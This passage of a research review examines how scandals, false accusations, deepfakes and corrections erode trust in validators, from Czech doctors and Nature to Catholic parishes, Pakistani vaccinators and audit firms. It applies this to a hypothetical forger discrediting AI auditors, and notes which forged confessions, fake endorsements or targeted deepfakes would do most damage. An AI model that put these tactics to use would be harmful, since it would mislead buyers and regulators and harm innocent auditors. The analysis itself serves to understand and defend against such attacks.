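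Another doctor can always contradict one doctor's endorsement. Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*, tested a message about the views of doctors in general. With the Czech Medical Chamber, which all the country's doctors must join, they surveyed 9,650 doctors in February 2021. Of these, 89% trusted the approved vaccines and 90% intended to take one or already had. A sample of 2,101 adults underestimated doctors' trust in the vaccines. Their average guess was 61%, and their most common guess was 50%.

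In March 2021 the researchers showed a randomly chosen half of those adults three charts of the doctors' answers. Two weeks later, people who had seen the charts estimated doctors' trust 5 percentage points higher than the others did, and doctors' willingness to be vaccinated 6 points higher. They had absorbed or remembered less than a fifth of the correction, but it still affected what they did. The researchers kept asking about vaccination until November, and from July, when any adult could get the vaccine, people who had seen the charts were about 4 points more likely to be vaccinated. Between 70% and 75% of the control group were vaccinated in that period, so seeing the charts once reduced the number of unvaccinated people by about one in seven.

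The estimated effect is 3.5 points with the adjustments that the researchers had registered in advance. By chance, the group that saw the charts had started out slightly less vaccinated and slightly more pessimistic about doctors' views, and adjusting for that gives 4.4 points. Two checks found little sign that people had falsely reported being vaccinated to please the researchers. When a different survey company put the question to the same panel, only two people who had reported a vaccination in the main survey contradicted themselves. Respondents who had seen the charts were also just as willing and able as the others to give details from their official vaccination certificates.

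Among the experiments described here, this one is the best evidence that validators change what people do, and the effect lasted. Bartoš and colleagues note that most such experiments find much smaller effects when they measure again after a delay. They suggest this effect lasted because "90% of doctors trust the vaccines" is simple enough to remember and gives people less reason to seek further opinions.

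Other research on consensus messages is mixed. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* (2015) reports that the message improved attitudes to vaccination and weakened belief in the discredited link with autism, though in a small, unrepresentative online sample. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* (2024) reports that people who perceive more scientific agreement are more likely to support vaccination, but finds no sign that the perception causes the support. Its studies date from December 2021, when vaccines had been freely available in many countries for months and about 73% of people in high-income countries had taken one. As in the American experiments, timing may explain the difference from the Czech results, since the Czech researchers reached people before most of them could get vaccinated.

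A forger would find it hard to attack a consensus directly. Proof that one Czech doctor took bribes would not change the 90% figure, so the forger would have to discredit the Chamber's survey. It would be easier to mislead the public about what doctors think. People started out believing that doctors were evenly split, and Bartoš and colleagues suspect that journalists had contributed to this belief by giving both sides equal time. Anyone who keeps a few dissenting doctors in the news can have the same effect without forging anything.

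### *Nature* endorses a president

In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, used this real event to test whether people trust a validator less after learning something they dislike about it. In the summer of 2021 he recruited 4,260 Americans. Half read a summary of the endorsement, with a screenshot and a link, and the other half read that *Nature* had redesigned its website. He compared Trump supporters with Biden supporters, leaving out the 9% who preferred somebody else.

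Trump supporters' trust that *Nature* was well informed fell by 0.85 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary), and their trust that it was unbiased fell by 0.63. Both are very large changes. Without the message, Trump supporters rated *Nature*'s knowledge 0.39 standard deviations lower than Biden supporters did, and the message made that gap about three and a half times as wide. Biden supporters' ratings hardly changed.

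The loss also affected behaviour. Zhang offered participants articles from *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic or news sites on how well vaccines worked against new variants. In the control group, 37% of Trump supporters asked for the article from *Nature*. The share was 14 percentage points lower among those who had read about the endorsement. The Delta variant was spreading quickly at the time, so people had good reason to want the information.

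The endorsement of Biden made no clear difference to which candidate participants thought had handled, or would have handled, the pandemic better, or to which they thought made better use of science. Zhang asked about opinions, not votes, nine months after the election, so the experiment cannot show whether the endorsement won Biden any votes in 2020.

Zhang also asked participants beforehand how likely it was that *Nature* had endorsed a candidate. Trump supporters who thought it impossible lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had. This suggests the first group was learning something about the journal, since irritation at being reminded of politics would have affected both groups alike. If so, a validator with a reputation for neutrality would lose more trust from evidence of bias than one whose audience already considers it partisan.

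Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general also fell, by 0.13 standard deviations for knowledge and 0.16 for impartiality. These drops were between 15% and 25% as large as those for *Nature*. This is the weakest of the main findings. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024), in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, reran the analysis from the data and got the same results, with trivial exceptions. Their further tests confirmed the loss of trust in *Nature*, but gave weaker support for a loss of trust in scientists as a whole.

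One of Zhang's smaller results comes closest to answering the attacker's question of whether a discredited validator also stops persuading people. After reminding the treated participants of the endorsement, he showed everyone a statement, attributed to *Nature*, that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Trump supporters who had just lost much of their trust in the journal were about as likely to accept the statement as those who had not. The estimated drop in acceptance was 0.05 standard deviations, and the margin of error rules out a drop larger than about 0.16. Most Americans had made up their minds about climate change long before, so the result may not hold for a subject that is new to people.

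Zhang's survey measured reactions once, minutes after the news. It doesn't show whether the distrust lasted a week or whether people outside a survey would have noticed the endorsement. Studies of real scandals could better answer both questions.

### What an attacker could gain

If a cleric's endorsement of a policy moves opinion by a point, discrediting the cleric can move it back by a point at most, and only among people who hear the accusation and believe it. The Czech charts had a larger effect, so an attacker could have undone more. Suppose a forged scandal about the Medical Chamber had reached half of the people who saw the charts and halved the charts' effect on them. Vaccination would have fallen by one point, a quarter of the four that the charts had added. In a campaign that reached a million adults, that is 10,000 people. When a forgery costs almost nothing, small effects on large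 audiences can be worth having, and an attacker trying to change a close vote might be content with less.

An attacker might do more damage by adding an endorsement than by discrediting one. Trump's support for the vaccine lowered vaccination intentions by more than any other endorsement raised them. A fake endorsement from a politician the audience loathes could therefore do more harm than an elaborate forgery about a doctor it mildly trusts. The *Nature* experiment suggests a similar attack on AI evaluators. A forged post in which an auditor's director campaigns for a presidential candidate would attract less scrutiny than a recording of a bribe, because it doesn't involve a crime. If people reacted as Trump supporters reacted to *Nature*'s endorsement, the auditor could still lose much of its credibility with half the country.

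The hospital considering the sepsis system differs from most of these participants, who already had views on immigration or vaccines. In the model Sarkar and Coppock use, a person asked for a view averages whatever considerations come to mind, so one more endorsement changes little for someone with twenty considerations already. Hardly anyone has that many about a sepsis algorithm. Apart from the company's own claims, the certificate may be almost all the hospital has to go on, so losing it could move the hospital's opinion by much more than a point.

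Formal rules increase the potential harm further. If the hospital buys only systems whose chance of being safe is above a set threshold, one recording can push a certified system below it. The hospital would then cancel the purchase, and every patient on its wards would lose the warnings. A European device maker that needs a notified body's certificate cannot sell without one, however favourable public opinion may be. In these cases, an attacker needs to persuade only one purchasing committee or regulator, rather than shift the opinions of millions of people by a point each.

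These few people are harder to fool in some ways, because they can ask for the files, commission a second test or postpone the decision. But they also have worries that online survey participants don't. A purchasing officer who privately thinks the recording is fake may still drop the auditor, because the officer is unlikely to be blamed for choosing a supplier without a scandal.

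## What real scandals did to churches, vaccinators, scientists and auditors

Zhang's experiment recorded only immediate reactions to the news about *Nature*. Researchers can follow the effects of real scandals for longer, using records such as church payrolls, vaccination cards, citation counts and share prices. They cannot choose at random which parish or audit firm has a scandal, so they need another way to estimate what would have happened without it.

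### Catholic parishes after an accusation

Bottan and Perez-Truglia (2015), in *Losing my religion*, studied child sexual abuse scandals in the US Catholic Church between 1980 and 2010. They took a public list of accused clergy from Bishop Accountability, an organisation that collects documents on the subject, and found the first newspaper article about each accusation. They recorded where the priest was working when the news broke and where the abuse had allegedly happened, often decades before. They counted a scandal at each of these places, 3,024 in total. They did not need to know whether an accusation was true, because they were measuring the effect of the news.

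Difference-in-differences estimates a scandal's effect by comparing the change in places that had one with the change over the same years in similar places that did not. If the number of church jobs falls by 5% in a zip code after a scandal, and by 2% in similar zip codes without one, the estimated effect is a fall of 3 percentage points. Simply comparing places with and without scandals would be misleading because accusations were more common in heavily Catholic areas, which differ from others in many ways, and so would comparing one place before and after its scandal, because Americans were leaving churches across the country anyway.

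This works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the scandal. An event study helps check this by measuring time from each scandal and estimating the gap between affected and unaffected places in each period before and after. If the affected places were already declining faster, the gap would appear before the scandal. In the two years before a scandal, the gap in religious employment was 0.1%, with a standard error of 0.5%, so there is no sign of an earlier decline.

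The history of the scandals also supports the method. Decades often passed between the abuse and the accusation, so the date of the accusation had little to do with how the local church was faring. Many accusations followed the *Boston Globe*'s January 2002 reports on John Geoghan, a former priest with a long record of abuse.

Bottan and Perez-Truglia found that employment in religious organisations of all denominations fell by about 3% in the zip code of a scandal. Catholics made up about 30% of the population in the affected counties, so if only Catholics left, their participation fell by about 9%. The area also lost about one Catholic school for every 15 scandals.

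The researchers also used survey answers from people raised as Catholics, because a diocese might cut jobs to pay for lawsuits even if attendance held steady. Four or more years after a scandal, the share who still called themselves Catholic was 10 percentage points lower than it would have been without the scandal. The share who went to church more than once a month, which averaged 61%, was 12 points lower.

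Little of this happened at once. Over the first three years, religious employment fell by only 1.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. The loss grew for about four years, then held steady, and had not reversed more than ten years after the scandal. Bottan and Perez-Truglia attribute the growing loss partly to later news, as more victims came forward and courts and bishops imposed penalties. An earlier study compared accusations with Catholic school enrolment in the same year and found only small effects, probably because they had not yet had time to grow.

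People stopped attending, but the survey provides no evidence that they stopped believing. Belief in God rose by an estimated 0.6 points and belief in an afterlife by 1.2 points, and neither change differs clearly from zero. The standard error for belief in God is 6.7 points, so that belief could have fallen by several points, but probably not by as much as attendance. As in the *Nature* experiment, the validator lost more support than the ideas it had endorsed, perhaps because people had held those ideas for most of their lives.

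The scandals also harmed people who had no part in them. Charitable giving reported by taxpayers fell by 1.3% in zip codes where a scandal occurred. Bottan and Perez-Truglia estimate the national loss at about $2.4 billion a year, whereas the Church's lawsuits and other direct costs came to about $3 billion over four decades. Employment at soup kitchens, homeless shelters and other social services fell by 3.6%.

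The news did as much damage in a town the accused priest had left long ago as in the town where he now worked. Distance mattered more. Religious employment fell less than half as much in neighbouring zip codes, and one zip code further out it did not fall at all.

### Where the members and the money went

Hungerman (2011), in *Substitution and Stigma*, tested whether a Catholic scandal drives people to other churches or puts them off all churches. Other denominations should gain members if people treat churches as alternatives, but lose members if the scandal discredits clergy in general.

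Hungerman compared states with many accusations to states with few, before and after the *Globe*'s reports. Nearly a thousand Catholic officials were publicly accused for the first time in 2002, almost 140 of them in Massachusetts. He estimates that the Church lost 2 million members because of the scandal, about 3% of American Catholics. Other denominations gained members, and by his rough calculation they received at least $3 billion more in donations over the next five years.

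When people left the Catholic Church, Baptist churches gained a lot, even though they are among the Protestant churches least like it. The Episcopal Church gained nothing measurable, though its structure and teaching are close to Catholicism. Hungerman considers whether angry Catholics chose a very different church to punish their own, but he thinks people may often switch between dissimilar churches for ordinary reasons.

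He also found that the number of people with no religious affiliation rose over time. Survey data from Bottan and Perez-Truglia show that during the first three years, other denominations took in most of the people who had left, but after that most of the leavers reported no religion. A researcher who stopped after three years would have concluded that the scandal moved believers between churches. The later move out of religion also explains why total giving stayed down although other churches had received more.

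Kashner and Pienkny (2025), in *Churches and Local Economies*, report preliminary results on the Southern Baptist Convention, whose churches govern themselves. Using a 2019 newspaper investigation, they identified 125 pastors convicted of sex crimes and compared the pastors' counties with similar counties elsewhere. Baptists in the affected counties went to church less often after the conviction and were still doing so four years later. Attendance among non-Baptists did not change.

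Unemployment rose by about a quarter of a percentage point in these counties, and the share of adults in the labour force fell by a similar amount. The same happened where a pastor had died and the church had closed, which suggests that people lost jobs because they lost the contacts they had made at church. Kashner and Pienkny also report a 25% rise in opioid deaths after a conviction. That would be a very large effect for one pastor's crime, and they found no change in broader measures of health, so the finding needs confirmation.

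Courts had established the guilt of all 125 pastors, whereas the Catholic data include accusations that nobody ever tested. Attendance fell in both cases, so people do not seem to wait for a verdict before staying away.

### The CIA's sham vaccination campaign

Vaccinators in Pakistan had an organised enemy, unlike the Church in the two studies of Catholic scandals. By early 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, and it wanted DNA from the children there to compare with his sister's. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who ran a hepatitis B vaccination campaign as cover and hired health workers who did not know its real purpose. It is still unclear whether they obtained any DNA. The *Guardian* exposed the operation in July 2011, two months after US forces killed bin Laden.

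The Pakistani Taliban had been trying to discredit vaccination since the early 2000s, according to a research brief from the Cato Institute. Their preachers claimed that polio vaccination was a plot to sterilise Muslims. This was false, but they could now point to a vaccination campaign that had been a foreign plot. A June 2012 fatwa warned that "polio agents could also be spies" and cited Afridi as proof.

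*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) measured how the news affected vaccination. The news reached all of Pakistan, so there was no unaffected group to compare with. Instead, the paper used difference-in-differences to compare places with more and less support for Islamist parties in the 2008 vote, because the propaganda was likely to work better where that support was higher. It also compared children by date of birth. Most Pakistani babies who get a first polio dose get it within three months of birth, so the parents of older babies had usually decided before the news broke in July 2011, while the parents of children born later decided after it.

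After the exposure, vaccination rates fell by between 23% and 39% in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support among voters, relative to districts at the 10th percentile.

These are relative falls, and the figures are smaller in percentage points. The survey counted a child as vaccinated only if the interviewer saw the dose on a vaccination card. By that strict measure, 45% of the children had received a first dose against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, and 28% a first dose against measles. The estimates in Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann's 2021 working paper imply that each rate fell by 10 to 11 points, which is a relative fall of 23% for the first vaccine and 39% for measles. The range in the published article therefore mostly reflects how many children were getting each vaccine to begin with.

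The method measures only the gap between districts, so it would miss an equal fall in vaccination rates everywhere. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found that rates stayed stable in the districts with the fewest Islamist voters, so such a fall doesn't seem to have happened.

Distrust seems to explain the fall in vaccination rates better than vaccinators staying away from hostile districts. A campaign of murders did begin in July 2012, but nearly all the children in the study were born before then, and the authorities held vaccination drives as often in the more Islamist districts as elsewhere. Parents' other choices also suggest distrust. In the more Islamist districts they took sick children to formal doctors less often and relied more on spiritualists, homeopaths and chemists, and more mothers gave birth with a traditional attendant.

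Polio cases then seem to have risen. Districts had an average of 0.8 more cases, roughly double the usual number, for each standard deviation of extra support for Islamist parties, which is about half the gap between the two groups of districts. About one infected child in 200 shows visible symptoms, so a few extra cases can mean that the virus is widespread.

The *Guardian*'s report and the Taliban's campaign came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. Two findings suggest that the propaganda mattered more than the news. The fall was larger in districts where more people got their news from religious leaders, gatherings or family instead of newspapers and television, which had covered the ruse but generally supported vaccines. It was also about 3 points larger for girls, whom the rumours named as the main targets of sterilisation. However, the data on news habits come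 from a 2013 survey, and the scandal may have changed those habits by then.

The CIA's sham vaccination campaign used a real hepatitis B vaccine that was, as far as anyone knows, safe. Parents still turned against the vaccines for polio, measles and diphtheria, which the CIA had not used. Like an altered leak, the Taliban's campaign against vaccines mixed true claims with false ones, and parents could not easily tell them apart.

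Unlike the churches, the vaccinators seem to have won back some trust. The scandal's effect was weaker for children born after mid-2012, when vaccination teams began recruiting religious leaders and carrying books of pro-vaccine fatwas. These leaders were what Glaeser and Sunstein call "surprising validators", since parents who distrusted the government might still believe a cleric. But districts did not get this help at random, so the recovery could have had other causes.

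Other medical scandals have lasted much longer. In the Tuskegee study, US researchers withheld syphilis treatment from Black men to observe the disease. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann cite Alsan and Wanamaker (2017), who found that Black men living near Tuskegee used formal medicine less after the study became public.

### Citations after a retraction

When a journal retracts a paper, readers also have to decide whether to trust the author's other work. *The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2017) compared scientists who had a paper retracted with similar scientists who had not. Citations of the first group's earlier, unretracted papers fell by about 10%. A fall in citations is a rough measure of lost trust, because scientists who cite a paper are relying on it.

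Famous scientists suffered a larger penalty than others when a paper was retracted for misconduct, but not when it was retracted for an honest mistake. This fits Bayesian reasoning. Readers can infer little about an author's other papers from one mistake, but proof of fraud suggests that the author may have cheated before, and a famous author's earlier work had more credit to lose.

The penalty also reaches people who did nothing wrong. In *Guilt by association* (2019), Hussinger and Pellens studied people who had earlier worked with a scientist found guilty of misconduct but had no part in the fraud. The cases were decided between 1993 and 2008 by the US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct investigations in federally funded medical research. According to the University of Luxembourg, there were 856 of these collaborators, identified from publications in the five years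 before each case. Their work received 8% to 9% fewer citations afterwards than a control group's.

That is nearly as large as the 10% loss for the retracted authors themselves. The two studies used different cases and controls, so the comparison is rough, but innocence seems to have protected the collaborators very little. The Office's published findings didn't protect them either, even though they name the guilty scientists and describe what they did, so anyone could tell them apart from their former colleagues.

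In Retraction Watch's *Work with someone who later commits misconduct?* (2017), Hussinger and Pellens said that the result is causal if one accepts the assumptions of their statistical model. The control group consists of people who worked with equally eminent but honest scientists. Collaborators of future fraudsters might still differ from this group in ways the publication record doesn't show, for instance by working in less careful laboratories.

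They attribute the result to stigma that spreads through mere association. Their main precedent is a study by Pontikes and colleagues of Hollywood during the Red Scare, which found that actors became less likely to get parts if they had worked with someone who was later blacklisted. Readers can reasonably behave this way, since a scientist who needs to cite one of five similar papers loses nothing by skipping the one by a disgraced scientist's former collaborator. But if most readers do this, the innocent collaborator loses many citations.

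Retractions can also harm whole fields. Azoulay and colleagues, as summarised by Hussinger and Pellens, found that papers on topics close to a retracted one also lost citations, and lost more when the cause was misconduct. Scientists also became less willing to start projects in the field. Some of this is sensible, because papers that built on a fraudulent result may be wrong too.

The spread of blame also makes fraud harder to expose. A scientist who notices a colleague's faked data has a reason to keep quiet, because they can expect to lose citations for having worked with that colleague. An audit firm employee who learns that a certificate is false has a similar reason, because the scandal would also make their own past reports less valuable.

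### The dispute over Arthur Andersen

The Enron scandal is the best known in financial auditing and the hardest to interpret. Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after a huge accounting fraud. On 10 January 2002, Andersen admitted that its staff had destroyed Enron documents. *Shredded Reputation* (Chaney and Philipich, 2002) examined what happened to the share prices of Andersen's other clients.

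They also used an event study, but over days instead of years. In finance, this means estimating how much a share would normally have moved with the market and treating any extra movement as a reaction to the news. Over the three days after the admission, Andersen's clients lost an average of 2% of their value, or $37.1 million each, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt study ties public perception of auditor reputation to companies' market value* (2002). Clients of the Houston office, which had audited Enron, lost 4%.

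Chaney and Philipich concluded that investors now thought less of Andersen's audits. Nothing new had come out about its clients, so the fall in their share prices seemed to reflect the value of an auditor's reputation. A model summarised by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) predicts that one bad report lowers the share prices of an auditor's other clients, because investors who cannot observe the auditor's integrity learn about it from all of its audits.

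Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*, instead attribute the extra losses, including those in Houston, to a sharp drop in oil prices in the same few days, combined with the mix of industries among Andersen's clients. That mix differed from those of the other four big audit firms, and the clients of Andersen's Houston office differed from those of its other offices. The researchers also examined two other dates on which damaging news about Enron came out, and found little sign that damage to Andersen's reputation had hurt its clients on either date.

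The dispute is hard to settle because the evidence depends heavily on three days. Difference-in-differences needs a comparison group that would otherwise have moved in the same way, and the clients of rival firms were a poor match when oil prices were falling. The church studies are much less exposed to this problem because they cover 3,024 scandals over thirty years, and no single event could coincide with them all.

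Even if the news about Andersen caused the losses, investors may have been worried that the firm would go bankrupt, rather than about the quality of its audits. American shareholders can sue an auditor after a fraud, so an auditor that might go bankrupt is worth less to them, however honest it is. Two later studies avoid this problem by looking at countries where such lawsuits were rare.

The German technology company ComROAD invented most of its sales while KPMG was its auditor. *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?* (Weber, Willenborg and Zhang, 2008) found that KPMG's other German clients lost about 3% of their value around the dates when news of the fraud came out. The losses were larger for companies with a greater need for a good audit, and more companies than usual dropped KPMG that year.

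*Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (Skinner and Srinivasan, 2012) examines ChuoAoyama, one of Japan's largest audit firms, which had failed to stop an accounting fraud at the cosmetics maker Kanebo. About a quarter of the firm's clients left after the regulator suspended it for two months in 2006. Large and fast-growing companies, which have more to gain from a trusted auditor, were the most likely to leave. Some clients may have left because the firm had to stop work, but that would not explain why these companies left more often than others.

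KPMG and ChuoAoyama are therefore better evidence than Andersen, the usual example, that reputation matters to an audit firm. Prosecutors indicted Andersen in March 2002, its clients left, and it gave up auditing public companies that year. The US Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

Andersen's clients may have been right to leave. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that their new auditors uncovered more fraud than usual. If the accusations against Andersen had been false, the clients would have paid to change auditors and gained nothing.

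Distrust of Andersen seems not to have spread to other audit firms. *Auditor Credibility Impairment Spillovers*, a working paper, reports that several earlier studies of the Enron period found little evidence of damage to other firms' credibility.

### Leaving a validator or doing without one

The measures of lost trust in the four fields use different units, so the sizes of the losses are not directly comparable. They can still show how far the damage spread and where people went instead.

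| Field | Loss of trust or custom | Effect on innocent parties | Where people went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic parishes | About 9% lower participation among local Catholics | Smaller losses in neighbouring zip codes; other churches gained members | Other churches at first, later no church |
| Vaccinators in Pakistan | 23% to 39% lower vaccination in the most Islamist districts, relative to the least | Vaccines and doctors unconnected with the CIA | Informal healers, or no vaccine |
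| Scientists | About 10% fewer citations of earlier papers | 8% to 9% fewer citations for past collaborators; related topics also lost | Other authors and other topics |
| Audit firms | 3% lower share prices for KPMG's German clients; a quarter of ChuoAoyama's clients left | Little sign of harm to rival firms | Rival firms |

Companies that left a disgraced auditor hired another because the law required them to have one. A scientist who avoids one author has to cite someone else. Catholics and Pakistani parents had no such obligation, and many ended up with no validator. The hospital deciding on the sepsis system is more like the parents if it is in the United States, where no law requires it to use an AI auditor. A European device maker that needs a notified body is more like the companies.

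How far distrust spreads seems to depend on what an accusation is about. The Catholic scandal concerned Catholic clergy, and other denominations gained from it for a time. The Andersen scandal concerned one firm's conduct, and its rivals fared well. In Pakistan, the Taliban accused vaccination itself, so parents had no rival vaccinator to turn to. These cases partly support the idea that "everyone in this business lets the client edit the draft" would do more harm to auditing than "I wrote 85". They cannot prove it, because the four fields differ in so many other ways.

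Inside the accused institution, distrust spread through personal and local ties, to the next zip code, the town where the priest had once worked, and the scientist's former co-authors. At an audit firm, it would spread to the accused tester's other clients and to colleagues who signed reports with that person. Their work could lose value even if they were all honest.

The effects varied even more in duration than in size. The parishes had not recovered after ten years, while vaccination in Pakistan began to recover within about a year. One reason may be that new parents decide about vaccines every year, whereas a Catholic who has left must decide to come back. Buyers of AI systems may fall between the two. A hospital that has dropped an auditor has little reason to reconsider until its next purchase, but by then different people may be making the decision.

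Most people stayed, even when the accusations were horrifying and largely true. About nine in ten Catholics kept taking part after a scandal in their own zip code, and three-quarters of ChuoAoyama's clients stayed with the firm after the regulator suspended it. An attacker who wants to destroy a validator outright would usually need a prosecutor or regulator to act against it, as one did against Andersen.

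### Why a forged scandal might do less

All these estimates come from accusations that people believed, in most cases because the accusations were true. If a forged accusation convinced half as many local Catholics as the real ones did, and those people reacted in the same way, participation would fall by 4% or 5% instead of 9%. But the studies don't show whether the right proportion is a half, a tenth or nearly all.

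Hungerman notes that some accusations against priests turned out to be without merit, and he suspects that an accusation could keep people away even if a court later acquitted the priest. Neither he nor Bottan and Perez-Truglia estimated the effect of false accusations separately, and there may have been too few to make that possible.

True accusations also tend to bring out more evidence. After the first article about a priest, other victims often came forward and the Church imposed its own penalties, and attendance fell most over those years. After a forged recording of an auditor's director, no real victims would come forward and no genuine second document would surface. If the forgery had only the effect of a first article, the church data suggest the loss would be hard to distinguish from zero. The forger could keep the story going by making more recordings, but each one would give investigators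 another chance to find a mistake.

The choice of scandals probably also makes the estimates too high, because researchers rarely write papers about accusations the public ignored. Newspapers reported abuse by Catholic clergy in the early 1990s, but by Hungerman's account this did little to hurt the Church's reputation. The 2002 scandal may have done more harm because there was evidence that Church leaders knew about Geoghan and kept moving him to posts where he had access to children, which people seem to have found harder to forgive than employing an abuser.

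A forger could get around some of these limits as the Taliban did, by attaching a false claim to a real scandal. Each new report about the scandal would then keep the false claim in circulation.

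## Experiments on false accusations and corrections

Experiments can measure what the studies of real scandals could not, the harm that a false accusation does to an innocent person.

### Attacks on scientists

Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, tested how people judge a scientific claim when the scientist behind it is attacked. Their participants were 439 American college students and, in a repeat of the experiment, 199 adults from 39 US states. Everyone read a series of claims by named researchers, such as Dr Martinez's claim that an ingredient of a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. The claims were invented or obscure so that participants would not already have a view.

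Participants saw some claims alone and others with a sentence attacking the study, the scientist or both. They rated their attitude to each claim on a six-point scale. The table shows how much lower support was for claims with an attack than for the same claims alone.

| Attack | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Investigators found that the scientist faked data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
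| Investigators found that the scientist faked data in an earlier paper | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist has been a paid consultant to the manufacturer | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The scientist's degree is from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Colleagues consider the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Barnes and colleagues had expected faked data in the study itself to hurt a claim the most, and purely personal attacks to hurt it less than criticism of the evidence. Instead, attacks citing past fraud or a consulting fee hurt the claim about as much as a flaw in the study did, and the differences could be due to chance. The remarks about a poor degree and sloppy work had no clear effect in either group.

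The consulting fee lowered ratings of the foot powder claim by about 12 points on a 0-to-100 scale among the students and 17 among the adults. Clergy endorsements moved opinion by about one point in Sarkar and Coppock's data, probably in part because those participants already had views on the subject, whereas people judging the foot powder had only the scientist's word.

If hospital staff reacted like these participants, a forged chat in which the lead tester says the company's renewal pays for the whole team would do about as much damage as one in which the tester admits inventing the 85% figure. The remark about copying a number across would do little damage. Campaigners already make accusations about money. Barnes and colleagues cite a finding that 91% of anti-vaccine websites allege conflicts of interest in medicine.

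Attacks on competence may have had a weak effect partly because of their wording. The fraud charges came from a team of official investigators, while the charge of sloppiness was gossip among colleagues. A specific, official-sounding finding of incompetence might have a stronger effect. The audience also matters. Barnes and colleagues mention research by Wolters and others in which a researcher's methods counted for much more than funding, possibly because the participants were scientists. A purchasing committee with a statistician on it might overlook the fee and worry about the careless test.

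Nobody in the experiment disputed the accusations, and participants had no reason to doubt them. The figures therefore measure the harm done by an accusation that people accept. A forgery that some readers suspect should do less harm.

### Fake video and fake text

A forger can produce a false confession as text or video. Experimental results conflict on whether video is more persuasive than text, though it might seem so because it resembles what people see and hear for themselves.

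Barari, Lucas and Munger, in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, worked with a professional actor to make deepfakes, which are videos that AI has fabricated or altered. They compared these with equivalent false stories in text and audio. The video deceived 42% of participants, the audio 44% and the text 42%, according to *Are Deepfakes More Influential Than Other Forms Of Disinformation?*. The deepfakes worsened opinions of their target about as much as other fake news and ordinary attack advertisements did, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*.

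*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 people in which fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal damaged an innocent politician's reputation and lowered people's intention to vote for the politician, but false text alone did not. Videos made with ordinary editing did as much harm as those made with AI.

Other research is just as divided. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review, describes two experiments where people found false messages more vivid and credible as deepfakes than as text. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* reports two studies where home-made deepfakes fooled people but may not have worked better than plain text. Dan's result deserves some extra weight because it covers several kinds of scandal, while a result from one story may depend on that story. A forged typed chat might therefore work as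 well as a deepfake, or it might lose most of the effect.

An older experiment suggests that the choice of audience can also matter. In *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?*, Dobber, Metoui and colleagues (2020) showed some of their 278 participants a deepfake of a Dutch Christian Democrat making a disrespectful remark. Those who saw it rated him 4.31 on average, against 4.62 in the control group, a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations. His party's rating did not change overall. But among strongly religious people who had voted for the party, his rating was 0.71 lower, and the party's rating was lower too. That group was small, and the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Still, an attacker who needs to persuade a single purchasing committee can tailor a forgery to its members more closely than anyone could to an electorate.

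Newer tools can make a fake confession about as damaging as a real one. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026), an actor played a vegan influencer who confesses to her followers that she ate meat. The researchers also generated the same confession with AI, using only a three-minute video of the actor telling an unrelated story. When given no warning, 49 of the 56 people who saw the AI version concluded from it that she had eaten meat, as did 50 of the 60 who saw the real performance.

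### What a correction leaves behind

In the model described earlier, an accused auditor who can prove that the recording is fake should regain all the lost trust, because a recording that everyone knows is forged carries no information.

In *Belief Echoes* (2016), Thorson reports three experiments in which negative information about politicians kept shaping attitudes after a correction had discredited it, even when the correction came immediately. She calls the remaining effect a belief echo. Her 2014 dissertation, also called *Belief Echoes*, describes two ways an echo can arise. One is emotional and largely unconscious, because the accusation affects people more strongly than the correction does. The other is deliberate, where people accept that the charge is false but reason that its existence makes other charges more likely to be true. That reasoning would be sound only if false charges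 tended to be made against guilty people. People reasoned this way more often when the false charge fitted what they already thought.

Politicians whom people caught making false claims also paid a price in Thorson's experiments. An anonymous forger would not.

Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, measured the lingering effect of false accusations in two experiments with 437 and 517 Americans. Participants read short biographies of fictional candidates and then saw two mock social media posts about each. For some candidates, the first post accused them of misconduct and the second refuted the accusation. Others faced an accusation without a refutation, or no accusation. Each participant saw all three kinds of candidate, and the researchers varied which candidates were accused across participants.

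Participants rated candidates who had faced a refuted accusation lower than candidates who had never been accused. The effect size (the average gap divided by how much the gap varied between participants) was 0.56 in the first experiment and 0.50 in the second. Within half an hour it had fallen to 0.27 in both, and in the second experiment it was still 0.27 two days later.

The refutations nevertheless reduced the damage considerably. Accusations lowered candidates' ratings from their starting level by an effect size of just under 0.4 when refuted and about 1.3 when not. Even so, when participants had to vote for one of two candidates, they were less likely to pick one with a refuted accusation than one with a clean record. A hospital choosing between two equally good auditors faces a similar decision, and slight remaining unease about one of them could determine its choice.

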